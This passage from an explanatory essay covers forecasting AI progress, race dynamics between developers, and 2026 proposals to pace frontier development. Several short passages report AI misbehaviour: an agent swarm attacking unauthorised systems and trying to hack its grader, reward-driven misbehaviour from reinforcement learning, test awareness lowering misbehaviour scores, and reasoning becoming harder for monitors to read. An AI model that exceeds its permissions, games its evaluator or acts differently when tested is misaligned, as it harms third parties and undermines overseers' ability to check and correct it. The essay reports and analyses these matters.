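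- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing isn't.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing at all times isn't.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, both racing and pacing are stable for any effective hazard from 0.5 to 1. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it grows with β, the harm a rival's progress does to a firm. If β were zero, the range would shrink to a single point. Taxpayers are close to this case, because their income hardly depends on how much a stranger earns. This is a good reason to trust a measured elasticity more for taxpayers than for AI developers.

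Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. Armstrong's teams use information only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms also use it to check that a rival is keeping to the slower pace. Suppose pacing means developing at half speed, and a firm can hide its latest capabilities for six months. If it secretly races during that time, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of hazards, if there is an upper limit on how high the risk can rise, pacing is possible only when this delay is short enough. An independent evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

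Openness can have mixed effects even between firms that want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be one that never stops. Both race until disaster when trust is low, but with moderate trust they may instead both stop at once. Detecting a rival's stop faster can then make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, a firm can safely stop first again.

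The number of developers can even determine whether a policy makes AI safer or more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at a critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the danger because firms spend some of them on safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). A limit on compute could therefore make AI more dangerous in a market with few firms and safer in a crowded one. Someone who measured the limit's effect in one market and applied the result to the other would get its direction wrong.

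The same research suggests why developers may lobby for rules that restrain them. A firm that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals, but a common rule would slow them too. A developer's public support for regulation therefore reveals little about how it would act if there were no rules.

### Do short forecasts speed up the race?

Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of early AGI could speed up its development by attracting money and talent. Such forecasts could also frighten rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that talk of a race between the United States and China could create one. They see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warn that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea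 "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying that promotes this idea comes from the technology industry, which would gain from policies that help it compete.

The idea has reached the American government. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But officials who talk about a race don't necessarily act as if they are in one. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

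The effect of forecasts is also hard to separate from the effect of real progress. A new model that performs unexpectedly well can both shorten forecasters' timelines and increase spending, even if no investor reads the forecasts. A good test would compare similar companies or governments that had seen different forecasts. Rendall and colleagues do not make this comparison, so their claim is plausible but unproven.

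In theory, AI developers could take more risks if a forecast convinces them that the race will be short. Suppose the prize for winning is 100 and unsafe development reduces a team's expected income by 3 each round, because customers may find out. A team that develops unsafely in every round loses 9 in a race of three rounds, which is small compared with the prize, but 150 in a race of fifty rounds, which is more than the prize.

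But a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can also slow development if it makes people more worried about disaster. In the LessWrong post's calculation, a higher chance of disaster eventually makes mutual pausing stable, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a higher hazard favours pacing. Company leaders who expected powerful AI soon were among those who called for pacing in September 2026. Such a forecast can therefore speed up or slow down development, depending on whether readers think more about the prize or the danger.

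### Taxpayers also plan, and developers may have little choice

Taxpayers are less passive than the comparison with AI developers suggests. In 1992, Bill Clinton announced plans to raise top tax rates, a year before Congress acted, so high earners had time to rearrange their income. Some taxpayers also coordinate. Chetty and colleagues found that many Danish incomes cluster at the thresholds where tax rates rise, largely because unions negotiate pay collectively. Tax payments are also concentrated in the United States, where the top 1 percent of filers paid 39 percent of federal income tax in 2006.

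Saez and colleagues warn that the elasticity is "not an immutable parameter", because governments can change it by closing loopholes or enforcing the law more strictly. They give a range for it but believe no study has estimated the long-run response convincingly, so tax economists know less than a single elasticity suggests. Still, the richest 1 percent includes more than a million households, and none of them can change the national total much on its own.

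Members of Congress react to budget estimates, even if most taxpayers don't. A tax cut that is set to expire has a lower estimated cost than a permanent one, even when everyone expects a later Congress to extend it. The tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire completely in 2011, and a 2025 law extended tax cuts from 2017. Legislators who write a bill to get a low official cost act much like a developer who trains a model to get a high test score.

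A more serious objection is that competition may leave AI developers no real choice, which would make them easier to predict than taxpayers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster would hurt every competitor, so the harm cancels out when a firm compares its options, and the firm chooses based on its fear of being second. In the first two-developer game, for example, if a disaster that harms everyone lowers all four payoffs by 10, racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does. If this is right, a forecaster could largely ignore developers' intentions and concentrate on how many chips they can buy.

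The loss from the danger cancels out only if the danger is the same whatever the developers do. If mutual pacing removes the danger, that loss is subtracted only from the other three outcomes. A developer whose rival paces then gets 3 by pacing and −6 by racing, so mutual pacing is stable, but so is mutual racing.

A developer may also gain less from racing than it expects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest in which one side gives up some safety for speed while its rival pauses. If the two start out equal, racing can raise the first side's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when the technology is fairly predictable, but only to 54 percent when it is ten times as uncertain.

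Much therefore depends on how many developers are close to the lead. Two developers can each remove much of the danger by slowing down if the other does the same, but among twenty, one developer's restraint achieves little and agreement is much harder to reach. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. Developers' choices are then less likely to change a trend when many firms are close to the lead than when only two or three are.

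## What happened when developers proposed to slow down?

In 2026, people at several leading AI developers began to argue in public that AI was advancing too fast. They had more power than anyone else to change the trend, but each company had reason to fear that its rivals would not slow down.

In July, 1,171 employees of these companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down alone, because each company is under intense pressure not to. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

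The statement committed nobody to anything, but it could still affect what developers do. In the stag hunt version of the two-developer game, a developer slows down only if it thinks its rival probably will too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

### Promises and requests

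In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

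In 2023 Amodei saw little point in a slowdown, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to one of the three steps in his plan, which was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. It had not yet promised to slow down. Limits on the pace of progress would have to wait for agreements among companies in democratic countries, and later for agreements with authoritarian governments. Some of the agreements among companies would need government help to be legal.

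The proposals raised an antitrust problem almost at once. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk, amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

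Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a customer could argue that a joint slowdown means a worse product for the same money. A legal analysis in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about these rules discourages developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It cites a market-leading company that expects to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably do the same. Such a company needs to know what its rivals will do, but asking them is legally risky.

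### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to go beyond a set limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

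Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects this method to become less reliable as models improve.

He chose loss because he thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly when models get better at predicting text, regardless of how much of the research AI does. Extending the recent trend, he expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and that an unreleased OpenAI model from November had reached 0.732.

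If developers set the first limit at 0.70, OpenAI would reach it in about two and a half months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured since February 2026, or in about a year and a half at the earlier rate. If the recent fall was only a burst of delayed progress, as gw suggested, it might be some time before the limit restrained OpenAI.

Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who considers loss a natural measure to build limits around.

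Developers would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and loss is an average per token. In a hypothetical example, a model that divides a passage with a total loss of 800 into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.8 per token. A model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 1,250 tokens has a loss of 0.64. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

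### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He agreed that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that it does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 comes from a longer series that 机器之心 reports. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

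| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

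A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. They could train a model partly for a goal other than next-token prediction, or change how they finish pretraining, and the final product might be just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by doing this. But to get a low score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

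Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. Developers who could not improve their pretrained models would probably start from smaller, cheaper ones and use much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, practice settings that reward a model for success. If one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach the model to pursue high scores or misbehave in other ways.

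As early evidence, Anthropic published misbehaviour scores (lower is better) for four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models got larger and stronger. But this comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not directly test the effect of a limit. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score.

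Lower loss also carries a danger. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. The published evidence is too limited to show which danger is greater, and therefore whether a limit on loss alone would make AI development safer.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

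Kaplan does not think a limit on training compute would work well either. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed the same day that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations, the threshold California and New York use in their frontier AI laws. Because algorithms are improving quickly, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any single training run.

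### Unused algorithms and catch-up growth

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reached a more favourable verdict. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considered a simple version in which developers train no model with lower loss for at least the next few months.

They agree with Kaplan that developers could game the measure, and give an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Loss depends on the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next. This model gives any Z a probability of zero, so its loss on text containing a Z is infinite. By this measure, it would be the worst model in the world and would comply with any limit.

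An auditor would catch that trick easily, but others are harder to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or to train its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to bring out any hidden ability with extra training.

They worry more about an overhang. A limit on loss stops developers from training better pretrained models but not from discovering better training methods, so unused methods pile up. If someone leaks or steals them, another developer can advance quickly. If the limit ends or a company breaks it, developers no longer bound by it can apply all the methods at once and perhaps return close to the original trend.

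Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year, and a limit then holds it flat for a year. During that year researchers find improvements at two thirds of the usual rate, because they can't test their ideas on the largest models. When the limit ends, they have 10 points' worth of improvements to apply in their next few training runs. A forecaster who extended the flat year would miss this jump. One who ignored the limit would be 15 points too high just before it ended, but only 5 points too high once researchers had applied those improvements.

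The sharp fall in OpenAI's own loss may be an unplanned example, if gw is right that it came from stored-up improvements.

Larsen and colleagues still think developers should adopt the limit. In the invented example, models are weaker all year than they would have been without it, and they remain four months behind the old trend even after the jump. An overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. The jump might never come if developers keep the limit or raise it in small steps. Almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. Pachocki's creates somewhat less than a cap on all capabilities would, because developers can keep using their improvements to later stages of training.

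They also expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, after which developers could amend the standard. They think leaving out reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete but probably not harmful, while Kaplan thinks the shift to reinforcement learning could itself add danger. They accept that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for a developer to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then probably build still smarter AI despite the limit, so a lasting slowdown would need to cover more than loss.

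They want a reasonable third party to judge whether developers comply, and would like the proposal much more if it restricted the build-up of unused methods. Developers could do this by limiting research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. Each company would log how it uses its chips and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without pacing and 20 percent with it. They believe that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. The overhang here would be the compute itself, which a company could move back to capabilities research.

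### Six weeks

On 24 November, while researchers were debating how to measure a slowdown, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

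Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would limit the pace of development and require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

This time Anthropic had also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026)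 reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

The six-week delay may slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers keep working during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January should use better methods than one started in November would have.

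The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on how strongly AI speeds up research. The same group's *AI 2027* scenario probably predicted that speedup too early.

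Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. In a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a new generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The data that Kaplan published four days later fit this suspicion, because they include a new internal model from November with a lower loss than any earlier Claude, but they don't prove it, since a company can finish one model and still be ready to start the next. Another reader replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking what Anthropic had planned to do with its chips in November and December.

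### When a trend line is also a proposal

Pachocki extended OpenAI's loss curve to persuade developers to slow down. If they stop above 0.70, the loss will not reach the level he extrapolated to, but his post will have achieved its purpose. His extrapolation is therefore a baseline projection, like the CDC's Ebola figures, except that he works for one of the few organisations that can change the outcome. A forecaster who uses it as a prediction leaves out the slowdown he published it to encourage.

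Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic expects these numbers to change if developers coordinate on the pace of AI development.

Once a limit on loss is in force, the loss curve also becomes harder to interpret. It might flatten because developers have slowed down, because they have made their loss look worse, or because they have moved staff and chips to reinforcement learning. In the last case, capability could grow faster than before. In a hypothetical example, a capability index rises 14 points a year, 4 from better pretraining and 10 from reinforcement learning, and the limit removes the 4 points. If the extra staff and chips raise the gain from reinforcement learning by a quarter, to 12.5 points,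 progress slows a little. If they raise it by half, to 15 points, progress speeds up, and a forecaster who expected the limit to slow it gets the direction wrong.

Nobody knows the real division. Reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns without better pretrained models, though o3 shows how far it can go without them.

Other measures could also diverge. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that paces uses 51 percent of its compute to serve customers. Its revenue could therefore grow quickly while its research slowed, and a forecaster who judged the pace of AI by revenue would miss the slowdown. Some employees have discussed using models internally for longer before release, which would widen the gap between public and internal scores. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own index, and its best released model scored 179.4.

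### Had anything slowed by early December 2026?

No published measure of capability had slowed. Between August and November, the scores of Anthropic's internal models rose from 175.8 to 186.3, and their loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225. OpenAI's unreleased November model also had a lower loss than its best public one. Anthropic had clearly delayed only the start of one training run, and the two companies had not agreed on a common limit or how to measure it.

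Competition worked against a slowdown. Companies still feared losing their lead to one another, and Amodei also wanted to stay ahead of Chinese developers, whose models he estimated were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He argues that Anthropic can set a more effective example for its rivals when it leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy draws other companies into both a race to be safe and a race to build superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety standards are too low to make the trade worthwhile.

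Investors may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than one might expect. Anthropic had raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so its new shareholders had an interest in rapid growth. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Other news could have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious threat to the company.

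It was also too early to see an effect. Large training runs take three or four months, so a model Anthropic had started training in November would not have been ready until February or March 2027. If the January run begins on time, its model should be ready in April or May. Amodei has said Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then.

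## How can a forecast include responses?

The simplest way to include a response is to forecast something that people control, such as spending on compute, and then work out how it will affect capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this for METR's time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asking how the seven-month doubling time would change if investors stopped funding compute growth at its previous rate.

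### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is its training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how efficient its algorithms are. Suppose the horizon is proportional to A × C raised to some power γ. Growth rates then add up:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

These are logarithmic growth rates, so something that quadruples every year grows at ln 4, or about 1.39.

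Developers improve their algorithms by running experiments. If E is the compute they use for experiments, the yearly improvement in A in the model is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives A's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A must grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If A grows more slowly than that, the ratio rises and progress speeds up until A's growth reaches that rate. At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes only months.

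If developers also keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that could happen only if γ was constant, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is.

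They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, fourfold annual growth in compute gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month doubling time becomes 7 × ln 4 / ln 2.5, or about 10.6 months. Over five years, the horizon would then grow about 50-fold instead of 380-fold.

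Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030 and assumed that the amount of compute each dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate. Under these plans, compute would grow rapidly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On the old trend, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. It would reach an 80 percent success rate on one-month tasks seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed for longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

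A test of part of the model used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, the horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after correcting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Allowing for that flattening increases the forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

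The test supports a constant γ, but doesn't show that experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. When human researchers are added to that part of the model, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent, instead of 50. The main model leaves out research done by AI, so AI can't speed up its own development without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips.

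Evidence from 2026 has weakened that assumption. Time horizons and most of the measures that Epoch AI checked have accelerated, and Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. In the model, compute alone could explain that doubling only if research compute grew about sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

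This doesn't prove that AI caused the change. The first reasoning models also sped up progress, before AI could do much research. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. But forecasters can no longer safely assume a proportional link between compute and capability. The model is still useful for estimating what a cut in spending would do if nothing else changed. It takes the spending path as given, so it leaves out extra money that better AI models might attract, as well as new laws and deliberate slowdowns.

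### When AI speeds up AI research

Whitfill later helped to write a paper about the feedback that the 2025 model excludes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

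loop strength = return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms

Each round of improvement causes a larger one if the product is above 1, and a smaller one if it is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Each year, algorithms have become about three times as efficient and research effort has roughly tripled, which gives a return of 1. They use 6.5 for the last number, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The product exceeds 1 if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

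The loop strength is therefore about 0.6, too weak to sustain itself. But a 10 percent improvement in algorithms would still eventually lead to a further 6 percent, then about 3.4 percent and so on, for a total of about 24 percent. Feedback can more than double the pace of progress without becoming self-sustaining, so a doubling like the one at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that a runaway acceleration has begun.

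The 15 percent threshold is much less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year across all stages of training. If algorithms improved that fast while research effort tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which the estimated gain of 9 percent would exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If more effort produced the same progress, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

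The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, AI can improve it at most twofold. AI may also help with only some parts of training a model, and the remaining parts would limit the overall gain. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms but not much better at other work, in which case research would accelerate while the wider economy hardly changed.

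A fuller version of the model adds the investment loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already happening inside AI companies, though they don't have the data to measure it well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's GATE model includes a similar loop through the whole economy. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson produced one of the first formal models of AI takeoff speed, with compute at its centre.

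None of this settles whether an acceleration is coming. In a research note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Based on their model, the most useful measurement would be how much each gain in capability adds to research output, which only the developers can supply.

### The AI Futures Model

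The AI Futures Project models the research loop in more detail. Its AI Futures Model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), simulates how AI automates programming and then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. The new model put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

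In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought forward their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over its human programmers. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons currently take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

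By August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to base the forecast on extrapolating how much faster AI makes programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecast assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate.

After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They had updated the model less than three months earlier, and the chance of a speed-up that large by November was then below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive.

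All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Includes further speed-up from AI research? |
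|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extending Anthropic's data on automated research tasks | Late 2027 | No |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | No |
| AI Futures Model, adjusted to match METR's findings | February 2027 | Yes |

For the adjusted version, Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model has the right structure. But very few runs fit, and those that did have unusual parameters. If the model missed the speed-up because it lacks an important mechanism, those runs match November for the wrong reasons and may be badly wrong about February. The forecasters looked for the cause of the miss but could not reach a strong conclusion.

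They also depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. If the speed-up were 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. Still, the methods that simply extend recent trends also give dates in 2027 or 2028, so the forecast of an early arrival doesn't depend only on the adjusted model.

The 2027 forecast is also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The model can simulate AI taking over research, but not people deciding to stop it. Lifland and colleagues hoped people would stop it, and called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. Twenty days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay.

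| Method | Responses it contains | Responses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight trend line | Past responses, as part of the slope | Any change in how people respond |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Changes in compute spending that the forecaster enters | AI doing research, governments, deliberate slowdowns |
| AI Futures Model | Developers using AI for research | Investors reacting to progress, governments, deliberate slowdowns |
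| Cunningham and colleagues, full version | Developers using AI for research, revenue that pays for compute | Governments, deliberate slowdowns |

### Do extra parameters hide guesswork?

Adding responses to a model requires more numbers, and often nobody has measured them. A computational physicist made this objection in 2025 after working through the code behind the *AI 2027* timeline forecast. In about two fifths of the simulated futures, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. The forecasters had given little evidence for the 10 percent figure and had not varied it.

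That one number largely determined the result. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doubling times are 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and their total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point. It reaches a horizon of one month of work after about 28 months if it starts at 15 minutes, the value the forecasters used, and after about 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. Because the forecast barely depends on what AI can do now, measurements of current abilities give it very little support.

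The forecasters accepted several of the criticisms and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had promoted did not represent their typical simulation, and they added uncertainty about the 10 percent to a later version. But they defended modelling effects for which they had little data. If difficulty rises more slowly at long horizons, a plain exponential curve is also a guess, and they thought it was a worse one. They had published separate results for different forecasters, with medians from 2027 to 2032, so readers could see how much the forecast depended on judgement. They also challenged critics to produce a better model.

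As in budget scoring, a forecast that exaggerates a response can be worse than one that leaves it out, and each unmeasured parameter is another chance to exaggerate. Publishing a range for each parameter helps only if readers can also see which parameters change the forecast.

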